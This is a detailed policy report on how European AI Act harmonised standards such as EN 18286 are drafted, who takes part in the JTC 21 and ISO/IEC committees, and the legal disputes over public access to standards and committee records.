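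About 2,000 people a year lose a chance of a job because of discrimination. Under the Act's definition of risk, that harm is serious and nearly certain, and the company's likely losses do not count. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce such risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be acceptable.

The contrast is smaller in practice because ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for an impact assessment, so a competent auditor would expect the company to have considered the rejected applicants. But the standard lets the company set its own criteria for accepting risks.

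ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 also have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI responsibly while pursuing its own goals. Article 17 exists to make high-risk systems comply with the Act, so the screening company could not leave its main product out of the management system, though ISO/IEC 42001 would allow this. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft EN 18286 as a "home-grown" European standard in which quality means compliance.

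### What EN 18286 requires instead

EN 18286 applies to providers of AI systems in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system. Its content follows Article 17, because the Commission's request required the standard to cover every element of that article. A provider needs:

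- a strategy for complying with the Act, including a procedure for handling changes to the system
- procedures for design, development, testing and data management
- the risk management system that Article 9 requires
- a plan for monitoring the system after sale, and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities
- records, adequate resources and a clear account of who is responsible for what.

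Before selling its software, the screening company would have to identify the legal requirements that apply to it and decide how to meet each one. After the sale, it would have to collect information on how the software performed. If it then discovered the 2,000 rejections, it would have to correct the problem, even if handling complaints would cost less. It might also have to report the problem as a serious incident, since the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

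EN 18286 is still a management system standard, and it doesn't set a maximum rate of wrongful rejections. Other standards in the series are meant to cover accuracy, bias and datasets in more detail, but they may not set one either. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector, since an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the methods and that separate documents set the thresholds for each sector.

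A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse its procedures and records, but the certificate itself gives it no presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai note that management standards for AI already contain many of the same process obligations, and want European standards to import or refer to international clauses wherever possible.

### Common specifications, the fallback

The European Commission can also write the technical detail itself. *Article 41* allows it to adopt "common specifications", which carry the same presumption as a cited standard. It must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered a text that departs from the request or does too little to address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal, and none likely to be cited within a reasonable period.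 The Commission has to consult an advisory forum and submit its text to a committee of member states.

A company would then have three ways to show that it complies:

| Route | Who supplies the technical detail | What the company has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cited harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC | That it followed the standard |
| Common specifications | The Commission | That it followed the specifications |
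| Its own method | The company | That the method meets the Act's requirements and, if common specifications exist, does so at least as well as they would |

The Commission had grounds to adopt common specifications, because none of the standards it had requested was ready by the deadline of 31 August 2025. It chose to keep waiting for the standards, and the EU postponed the duties instead. The Act encourages such waiting. Under Recital 121, which the online legal database Springlex reproduces, the Commission should consider whether a delay is due to technical complexity before it turns to common specifications.

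The Commission probably also had practical reasons not to write common specifications itself. JTC 21 brings together organisations from more than 20 countries, according to slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), and the Commission would have had to settle the same technical questions with far fewer specialists. Its text might also have been short-lived, because the Commission must repeal common specifications once it cites a standard on the same requirements. Companies could then have had to reorganise their work twice in a few years. The power to write common specifications is still useful as a threat, because the Commission may use it if a standards body stalls for too long.

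### The most capable models are outside the request

The Commission's 2025 request covers high-risk AI systems but not the duties that the Act places on general-purpose models. Those duties are stricter for models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable ones. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Articles 40 and 41 would also allow harmonised standards and common specifications for the duties on general-purpose models. Until those exist, developers can follow a code of practice, though the July amendment confirms that following it gives no presumption of conformity.

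Advanced AI can still come under the standards when a company builds it into a high-risk system. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent runs on another company's model, both the model and the system are regulated. If the screening company replaced its software with an agent that read applications, ranked candidates and arranged interviews, the agent would be a high-risk system, and the company could use the harmonised standards for it. The model's developer would have separate duties, and the standards wouldn't specify how to test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

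The European case is therefore good evidence on whether standards bodies can turn broad legal duties into instructions that companies can follow and authorities can check. JTC 21 has a large market behind it and a definite legal text to work from, so if it struggles, a lack of incentives is unlikely to be the main reason. The case is much weaker evidence on whether the same committees could write useful standards for dangerous capabilities or loss of human control. Those subjects are newer, and the knowledge needed to write about them is concentrated in a few companies and government institutes. But a standard for a handful of frontier developers would avoid one of JTC 21's main difficulties, having to suit thousands of companies in unrelated sectors.

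### Beyond the EU

Trade law favours international standards. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for achieving a legitimate objective, such as protecting human health or safety. The agreement's code of good practice contains a similar rule for bodies that write voluntary standards.

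The EU lost a case under this article in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for one species, while an international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for other species with a qualifier, such as the country of origin. The WTO's Appellate Body held that Peru, which brought the complaint, had to prove that the international standard was an effective and appropriate way to achieve the EU's aims. Peru proved this, since consumers could tell "Peruvian sardines" from European ones.

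A country that objected to EN 18286 would have to show that ISO/IEC 42001 could achieve the aims of the AI Act. This would be harder than the argument about sardines, because a company can follow 42001 and leave its riskiest product outside the management system. It's also unclear how often the rule would apply, because the TBT Agreement covers goods but not services, and much AI reaches users as an online service. The rule probably gives the EU a reason to explain its departures from international standards, but not much reason to avoid them.

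JTC 21 still works with ISO and IEC on some standards. Nannini and colleagues list joint drafts on logging and on evaluating language-processing systems among the documents that support the Act. For quality management, though, a company that sells worldwide now faces two texts, one that many business customers recognise and another that counts under EU law.

Such a company might follow the stricter text everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of EU rules through global markets the "Brussels effect". It is most likely when keeping separate versions of a product costs more than applying the strictest rules to all of them. A company with one development team would have little reason to run two quality management systems. But it could limit the extra tests, monitoring and incident reports to products it sells in Europe, or keep its riskiest products off the European market.

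BSI's decision to publish EN 18286 as a British standard is weak evidence of the Brussels effect, because BSI belongs to CEN and CENELEC, whose members have to adopt European standards as national ones. Stronger evidence would be American or Asian companies using EN 18286 for products that they don't sell in the EU.

American laws also refer to AI standards, but give them a smaller role. A 1995 federal law requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own where practical. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave a company a defence if it found and corrected a violation itself and otherwise followed a recognised framework. The Act named ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. A 2025 Texas law includes a similar defence and names NIST's guidance on generative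 AI. Neither state required anyone to check whether ISO/IEC 42001 matched the duties in its law, as the Commission did for Article 17.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, applies directly to frontier developers. The largest of them must publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. The law doesn't name a standard they have to follow, and following one doesn't create a presumption that they have complied with the law.

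## Who writes AI standards, and who is missing?

When a law relies on a standard, the people who draft the standard help decide what the law means in practice. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), addressed to a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, explains that interested people and organisations can register with their national standards body and ask to take part in drafting. But few organisations can afford to participate well, and most of those that can are large companies.

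### What it costs to take part

National bodies charge membership fees and sell the standards. *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), an article from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, puts the price of reading a finished standard at hundreds of pounds. The standard also refers to other standards that cost money.

Travel adds to the cost of taking part. National bodies take turns hosting JTC 21's plenary meetings, which are held in person in cities including Dublin, Bath and Turin. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), experts typically cover their own travel and hotels, so someone without an employer to cover these costs has to pay them personally.

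The largest demand on participants is time. One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi about Big Tech staff working 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Natalia Giorgi, who follows standards for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), told Corporate Europe Observatory that consolidating feedback while participating actively in meetings is a full-time job.

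Newcomers spend much of their time learning the procedure. One of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought it would take more than 18 months to become comfortable with it. ISO and IEC normally give a project 36 months to reach its last stage, so someone who joined on the first day could spend half the project learning how to contribute. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents, in a committee where some members had worked on standards for twenty years.

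Anyone who wants to influence the European standards should ideally follow the international ones too. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC documents. A consumer group that attends only the European meetings may arrive after SC 42 has made the main choices. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that working at both levels would require twice the resources.

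A large company can treat the cost of taking part in standards work as an investment. Suppose, for illustration, that a new standard would cost it €5 million if it had to change its processes, but only €1 million if the standard matched what it already did. An expert who costs €200,000 a year for three years is worth the money if that person raises the chance of a match by more than 15 percentage points. A charity that defended job applicants might prevent much more than €4 million of harm, but the applicants would not pay it to do so. The benefit is spread across many people, most of whom don't know that the committee exists.

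### How staffing becomes influence

ISO and IEC give each country one vote, so a company has to work through national committees. A company with offices in ten countries can join ten national bodies and help each one form its position. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources both described companies doing this.

A single employee can matter a lot in a national committee. These committees may have dozens of members or more than a hundred, but an officer on one told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write. One employee who writes would then be at least a fifth of the writers.

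The voting rules make it easier to block a draft than to pass one. If all 45 participating countries in SC 42 vote on an enquiry draft and nobody else does, twelve votes against are enough to defeat it, because no more than a quarter of the votes may be negative. A company that persuaded twelve national committees to object on technical grounds could stop a draft that the other 33 supported. To pass its own draft, it would need 34 votes in favour.

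Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations to JTC 21. This role gives them a respected voice in the national debate and some freedom in how they present the result, but not control of the committee or a vote of their own. National committees reach their positions by consensus, and a head of delegation who departed from the agreed position would break the rules.

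Companies have more direct influence in the working groups, where experts speak for themselves and the convenor judges whether they agree. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make very similar points, which looked like consensus even though "they all have the same line manager". Company influence is harder to notice when it comes through consultants, because they don't have to name their clients. Sources also suspected that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office.

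Companies also gain an advantage when they write the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that work often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company can offer its internal policy, and everyone else then has to argue for changes to it. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the ISO/IEC standards relevant to JTC 21, and six of those editors represented companies.

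A person's national delegation also does not reliably show who employs them. ANSI, the American national body, supplies the chair of SC 42, but in January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory described the chair as a vice-president of the research arm of Huawei, a Chinese company.

All this shows that large companies have many opportunities to shape a standard, but not that they usually get what they want. They lost the most important publicly known dispute in JTC 21. An expert active in both committees said that American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee edited both 42001 and the European text, but JTC 21 still wrote EN 18286 to fit the law instead of using 42001.

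SC 42 has no comparable law to satisfy. The same expert said nobody there challenged its definition of risk until JTC 21 had to apply it to a regulation. Corporate staffing is probably a bigger problem where no outside authority checks the resulting standards.

### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so outsiders have had to estimate who they are. Two attempts from early 2025 point in opposite directions:

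| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Date** | Published January 2025 | Launched 14 March 2025 |
| **Sample** | 143 people, found mostly through LinkedIn | Experts who answered; the Commission cites no number or response rate |
| **Business** | 54 from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55% | No separate figure cited |
| **Others** | 23 from academia and think tanks (16%), 13 from civil society (9%) | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half |

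Corporate Europe Observatory searched for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles and added some whom others had named as members. It says that the list is incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every membership. The European Commission said there were more than 200 registered experts.

The members missing from the list could change the result. If there were 200 members and all 143 people on the list were genuine, the business share would be 39% (78 of 200) if none of the other 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and about 68% if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume that self-reporting is biased, but consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their place on the committee, and civil servants mostly don't.

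The questionnaire is even harder to assess. The European Commission cited it when replying to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, but the results are on an internal platform. JTC 21's inclusiveness group ran the questionnaire, so people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer it.

The two counts could also both be right. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as business, but a self-employed consultant might well have ticked "independent" in the questionnaire. If all 24 consultants on the Observatory's list were counted as independent, the business share would fall from 55% to 38%, and business would lose its majority.

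The Commission's position has also shifted. In January 2025, it acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of members and said it had access to the full membership list. It later explained that the list shows each expert's national body but not their employer, so its statement about the industry majority must have rested on something else, perhaps what its officials saw in meetings.

Neither count measures how much work each person does, so a full-time employee and a volunteer with five hours a week count equally. The numbers also don't show that the largest American companies dominate by headcount. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives in Corporate Europe Observatory's count worked for US corporations. That is about 13 people, the same number as represented civil society. The case against those companies depends on their experience, their working hours and their presence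 in several delegations.

Membership lists from national committees are better evidence, though only a few countries publish them. Corporate Europe Observatory classified more than half of the French committee's members as industry, 18% as academics and researchers, and 4% as civil society. The British committee also had an industry majority, and two of its 89 members came from civil society. On the Dutch committee, 30 of 52 members came from industry. National committees decide how their countries vote, so civil society seems to be weakest where the final decisions are made.

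### Civil society and small firms

Civil society takes part in JTC 21. The Commission names 5Rights, a children's rights organisation; Equinet, the network of equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit among the active participants. It also says that clearly more experts in law and fundamental rights are involved than in work on other product safety laws. Members of these groups told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were influencing the drafts.

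They bring knowledge that a software company may not have. In the example of the screening software that rejected women returning from maternity leave, an equality body might know from earlier complaints that a gap in work history is often a sign of caring for children. It could ask for a test of how the software treats such gaps. An engineer who only looked at overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

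EU law gives four organisations, one each for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses, the right to take part in European standard-setting, but none of them can vote. They have to persuade the national delegations. Dornier said it would be clear only after the voting whether the greater participation in AI standard-setting had any effect.

Small firms face much the same costs as charities. A company with ten employees can't easily spare one for committee meetings, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that most of the European companies on its list had only one representative. Small firms also want different things from a standard than multinationals do. A multinational saves money when European and international standards match, while a company that sells in one country gains little. Both have to pay for a long list of required documents, but the multinational can spread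 the expense over many more sales.

Small businesses hold one important post that the headcounts don't reflect. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents them, supplies the convenor of the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But a convenor is supposed to help the group reach agreement and cannot simply argue for small firms.

### Countries of the Global South

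SC 42 has members from many countries, and one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees called AI the most diverse standards process they had ever worked in. But others said that richer countries sent far larger delegations and spoke more, and that members from the Global South often abstained because they had taken less part in the work.

When some countries abstain, those that vote have more power. If 15 of the 45 participating members abstained and no one from outside the committee voted, only 30 votes would count. Eight votes against would then block a draft, instead of twelve. Companies with staff in the most active national committees would need to persuade fewer committees.

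The content of a standard can also suffer when lower-income countries are missing. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, higher-income countries led the work on international food safety standards. The standards improved safety, but lower-income countries found the added cost harder to bear, especially if they hoped to export food. An AI standard that required expensive tests could likewise be harder for a developer in Kenya or Bangladesh to afford.

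Language differences can make language models less fair. Roberts and Ziosi note that a model can carry assumptions from a majority language into other languages, with unintended results. A committee of English speakers might design a fairness test that a model passes in English but would fail in Swahili. A member country with no local expert in the working group would struggle to notice this before voting.

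### The frontier developers

Some of the companies that build the most capable models are missing too, though they can afford to attend. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have long taken part in standards work. Experts interviewed for the 2025 study said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent, which they attributed to a lack of tradition in such work. Cihon had noticed the same absence among leading AI labs in 2019.

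Frontier AI developers' absence from standards bodies lasted because they had little incentive to take part. Internet companies had good reason to help write the protocols they depended on, but a language model works without an ISO standard. An employee would also need many months to learn the standards procedure, and a developer could instead assign that person to an industry consortium that produces guidance much faster.

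OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, but a company can be certified without having helped write the standard. Corporate Europe Observatory's report, from the same month as Anthropic's certificate, names many technology companies with people in JTC 21 or national committees, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This is weak evidence that they were absent, because the report didn't name every company it found. Without public membership lists, it is hard to tell which frontier developers have joined since.

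Their absence matters most on subjects where they know more than anyone else, such as how to test a new model for dangerous abilities. Without them, a committee may write requirements that are out of date or impossible to carry out. Inviting them would add expertise but also increase industry's share of the members, which could easily make the committee less balanced.

### The American and Chinese governments

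The United States takes part in ISO and IEC through ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, so the federal government doesn't hold the American vote. The government has influence through NIST, which prepares material for standards bodies to use. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that NIST's AI risk management framework borrowed heavily from ISO's risk management standards and ISO/IEC's terminology.

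The Chinese state has traditionally controlled standard-setting much more closely, and a government agency represents the country in ISO. By 2023, its policy was to give industry a larger role and move closer to international standards. Chinese participation in JTC 21 appears small. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current representatives of Chinese companies, all from Huawei.

The EU has tried to limit foreign influence. Its 2022 standardisation strategy aimed to give more power to the member states' standards organisations. A year later, the Commission left ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had come to dominate it. Neither step does much to limit the influence of a foreign multinational that joins through its French or German office.

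### Why the Commission wants industry in the room

The European Commission defends a central role for industry because turning legal requirements into technical ones takes very technical skills, and most people who have them work in industry. It also argues that companies are the main users of harmonised standards, which they rely on for legal certainty, and that a standard drafted without them might be one that nobody could follow.

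The Commission used the first argument to reject one proposed reform. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to have rules on membership and conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict. The Commission replied that, in JTC 21, such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

Companies' technical knowledge is a good reason to have them on the committee, but a less convincing reason to let them outnumber everyone else. An engineer at a company that screens applicants is probably the best person to say how much an extra test would cost. That doesn't make the engineer a better judge than a rejected applicant of how many wrongful rejections are acceptable. The committee could require experts to disclose their employers and clients without excluding anyone, though this wouldn't change how much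 more time some members can spend on committee work than others.

### Attempts to widen participation

The most direct remedy is money. The EU gives yearly grants to the four organisations with a guaranteed role. These are the average amounts, which have to cover **all** their work on standards, from toys to machinery, and not only AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
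| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

That makes about €4.2 million a year. A Commission evaluation in June 2025 found that EU money offset most of these organisations' costs and that they were taking part in more technical work than before. They still struggled with the length and cost of the process and a shortage of people with the right skills. If a specialist costs €100,000 a year, ETUC's grant pays for fewer than four people to cover every industry in which workers have an interest.

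ANEC has experts in all the working groups of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, and ETUC is active in several, while ECOS mostly monitors the work. The EU also funds individual experts through the StandICT.eu project and has paid for outside experts from academia, small firms and civil society groups.

SBS and ETUC prompted JTC 21 to set up its **inclusiveness group** in January 2023. The group meets monthly under a chair from ETUC. It ran the questionnaire and used the results to propose improvements. By the time the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, the group had also helped publish ten issues of a newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. The newsletter helps people who can't attend every meeting keep up, but there is little public evidence that the group has changed the content of a standard.

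The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November on a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, found no maladministration and noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct and doesn't establish which organisations have the most influence in JTC 21.

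Two other projects try to make contributing easier. NIST's **zero drafts** are preliminary texts that the agency prepares with help from a wide range of people and then offers to standards bodies. The UK's **AI Standards Hub**, which the Alan Turing Institute has hosted since 2022, helps newcomers navigate the standards system. Both projects have run pilots that gathered comments on drafts from people outside the committees and passed them on.

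A zero draft could be especially useful to a charity or a small firm, because the first text often shapes the later debate. They could contribute to the draft without joining a national body or learning the voting rules. But the committee can still rewrite the text, and outside contributors would not be there to object. Some civil society representatives told Roberts and Ziosi that only full participation would give them real influence. The best test of these projects would be how many of the outsiders' suggestions remain in a published standard.

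Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the standards committees down. Many newcomers could not attend regularly, so others joined partway through and reopened questions that were nearly settled. Established companies can cause delays too. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that the fight over ISO/IEC 42001 held up the European work on quality management for more than a year.

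Much of the delay from newcomers seems to come from turnover rather than from the number of people on a committee. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, focused, sustained grants for academics and for experts from the Global South. A grant that kept one person on a committee for three years would probably achieve more than three one-year grants to different people, who would each leave before learning how the committee works.

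## Can outsiders see how the standards are written?

People who can't join JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, can see little of its work. Its papers are confidential, nobody publishes a list of its experts' employers, and the finished standards are for sale. These limits would be unremarkable for private associations writing voluntary documents, but the EU's highest court now treats some standards as part of the law.

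### What is closed

| Material | Who can see it |
| --- | --- |
| Agendas, minutes and working drafts | Committee members and some Commission officials |
| Experts' employers and clients | No public list |
| The draft at the public enquiry stage | Anyone, through a national standards body |
| The published standard | Anyone who buys it |
| A standard cited in the Official Journal | Anyone who buys it or requests it from the Commission |

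The restrictions come mostly from CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations, under which working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. A code of conduct also asks participants not to identify one another, or one another's employers, when they use information that isn't in the official minutes. The code wouldn't prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing a list of experts who had agreed to be named. The European Commission withheld the minutes from Corporate Europe Observatory, citing copyright and the protection of personal data.

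Suppose the experts drafting a standard on bias consider requiring providers of recruitment software to test how it treats applicants with gaps in their work history. A company's expert objects that the test costs too much, and the group drops the requirement before the public enquiry. An outsider who reads the enquiry draft can propose such a test, but can't learn that the group already discussed one, who objected, or what argument they need to answer.

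JTC 21 is more open than most committees. It has a public website and a LinkedIn group, and CEN and CENELEC say these efforts go beyond what is customary for other standards. But ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

### Why the texts cost money

Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, and the two organisations hold these rights for the benefit of the national bodies. The national bodies sell the standards, and the income helps pay for the staff who organise committees, edit drafts and run public enquiries.

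Suppose a national body earns €600,000 by selling 3,000 copies of a standard at €200 each. If free access halved its sales, it would have €300,000 less for this work. It could raise membership fees, but that would keep out more of the charities and small firms that already struggle to take part. Public money could fill the gap, though standards bodies might then depend more on the governments that fund them.

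The loss might be smaller than the standards bodies fear, because a company that uses a standard every day may still want its own copy. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have accepted the idea of "free readability" while defending their copyright. The phrase usually means that anyone can read a standard on screen but must pay to download or print it. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, already gives its standards away and relies largely on members' fees. That model also carries a risk, since many of the paying members are large companies.

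Free access could also cause European standards to diverge from international ones. IBF Solutions, which sells product-safety software, points out that many European standards reuse ISO and IEC texts, which are still for sale. People anywhere in the world could use the free European copy instead of buying one, so ISO and IEC might stop allowing the reuse. JTC 21 would then have to write more of its own text, and companies that sell worldwide would have to reconcile more European standards with their international counterparts.

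### How private standards became part of EU law

The first important ruling came from a dispute over crushed rock used beneath a youth centre in Dublin. Pyrite in the rock made it swell, which damaged the building, and the builder, James Elliott Construction, sued its supplier. The dispute involved a harmonised standard for such material, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether it could interpret the standard, since a private body had written it.

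In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard formed part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard, EU legislation determined what it had to achieve, and publication of its reference in the Official Journal gave it legal effects. The Court also stressed that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and check the result before publication. The Commission has since revised its template for requesting standards, written guidance for the officials who check them, and started citing standards in the Official Journal's series for legislation instead of the one for communications.

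*James Elliott* did not decide whether the public could read a harmonised standard without paying. In 2018, two non-profits that campaign for access to public documents, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, raised that question by asking the Commission for four CEN standards that support EU rules on toys and chemicals. *Is It Really All about the Money?* recounts that the Commission refused because CEN's copyright was a commercial interest that the EU's access-to-documents rules protect.

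The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal on 5 March 2024. An institution may withhold a document to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys* (2024), the Court found such an interest mainly because harmonised standards have legal effects that make them part of EU law, and the rule of law requires that people can find out what the law is. A rejected job applicant might need access to a standard to check whether the company that screened applications had followed it, if the company relied on that standard.

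This reasoning let the Court avoid deciding whether copyright protects harmonised standards. Its Advocate General, who gives independent advice on cases, had proposed that copyright should not protect them. In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), CEN and CENELEC welcomed the Court's decision not to follow that advice. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reported that lawyers for the two non-profits said the ruling would require "a full reset" of the European system.

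Standards bodies still sell harmonised standards, but the Commission accepts that it must disclose those that form part of EU law. EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI standard in this group, because the Commission has cited it. A charity can request the text from the Commission instead of buying it. CEN and CENELEC believe copyright may still prevent the charity from reproducing the text, for example by posting it online.

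### The dispute over ISO and IEC texts

In September 2024, the Commission decided to release international standards belonging to ISO and IEC in response to requests from the public. The two bodies asked the General Court to annul that decision. Their case, T-631/24, has three grounds, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025):

- The Commission should have consulted ISO and IEC before releasing their documents.
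- It failed to assess whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing **international** standards, as opposed to harmonised ones.
- It failed to assess whether disclosure would harm the EU's international relations.

The General Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Winning on the first ground might achieve little, since the Commission could consult the two bodies and then make the same decision. The second ground matters more for AI because JTC 21 bases many of its standards on ISO/IEC documents. When a European standard reproduces an international one word for word, releasing one text also releases the other.

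A separate case about cigarettes has probably weakened ISO and IEC's position. A Dutch foundation that works to prevent youth smoking wanted the authorities to enforce the EU's emission limits for filter cigarettes. The EU's tobacco directive relies on ISO standards to measure these emissions. According to IBF Solutions, the Court of Justice ruled on 21 April 2026 that people must have free access to international standards when a directive refers to them in this way. According to *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026), this applies even if intellectual property rights protect the standards, and the EU would be responsible for the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) stressed that the Court had again said nothing about whether copyright exists.

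Unlike the tobacco directive, the AI Act doesn't prescribe an ISO test, and companies can prove compliance without following a harmonised standard. But a harmonised standard can refer to an ISO/IEC document for a definition or method, and a reader with only the European text may not be able to tell what the standard requires. It's less clear whether the right to free access extends to the ISO/IEC document.

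### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Access to finished standards would not show how JTC 21 wrote them. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which handles risk and quality management. The Commission answered in August that the responsible department didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations.

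Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the European Commission to reconsider and, after a second refusal, gone to court. The Commission says it never received such a request, so the courts had no opportunity to decide whether the public has a right to these records. The access rules cover only documents that an institution holds, so the courts might also have had to decide whether the Commission "holds" a document that its officials can open on the committee's platform.

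Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July, before the Commission answered. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests on the committee.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the case law. She sent 13 questions and asked to inspect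 documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete. It accepted that it had to monitor the work closely and check the results, but rejected the argument that the 2024 ruling gave the public a right to the committee's papers. A draft gives no presumption of conformity and has no other legal effect, so the Commission reasoned that it isn't part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it. It took the same view of minutes, agendas and experts' contributions. The Commission considered that it had to refuse access because releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

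Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, she noted that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on whether an overriding public interest might also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The 2024 ruling may not require the Commission to release these papers, but it doesn't show that the public interest in them is too weak to outweigh commercial harm, which leaves a gap in the Commission's argument. Anjinho asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss the Commission's legal powers to require more openness and how it would handle requests for such documents.

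The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them. The announcement two days later was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She had still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to get standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and made "a series of suggestions" for doing so, which the published summary of the decision doesn't list.

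This falls short of Corporate Europe Observatory's demands. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and she addressed them to the Commission instead of CEN and CENELEC, which control the documents. The suggestions still put some pressure on the Commission, which has already obtained documents from the standards bodies for the inquiry. The Commission could probably ask for more openness the next time it requests a standard.

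### Should a draft be as open as a law?

The Commission's case for confidentiality depends on later checks catching any bad clause in an early draft before it does harm. Any interested party can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, the Commission reviews the final text before citing it, and member states or the European Parliament can object afterwards.

They work less well when the Act allows several answers. In the recruitment example, a standard might meet the Act's requirements with or without a test for gaps in work history. The Commission, which can't change the technical content of such a standard, would have no grounds to restore the test. Only the experts who left it out would know why.

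The harm from disclosure also depends on the document. People could use a nearly final draft instead of buying the standard, so publishing it might cost the standards bodies money, but it's hard to see how publishing a list of experts' employers would. The Commission told the Ombudsman only that someone would have to assess how publishing the committee's composition would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

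Publishing minutes is harder to justify, because experts may compromise more readily when their employers and competitors can't read what they said. CEN and CENELEC could instead publish summaries of the arguments on each disputed clause without naming the speakers. Outsiders would know which objections they had to answer, though they would still need a list of the experts' affiliations to judge whether one industry dominated the group. Neither the summaries nor the list would exclude AI providers, which was the Commission's objection to adopting the rules for its own expert groups.

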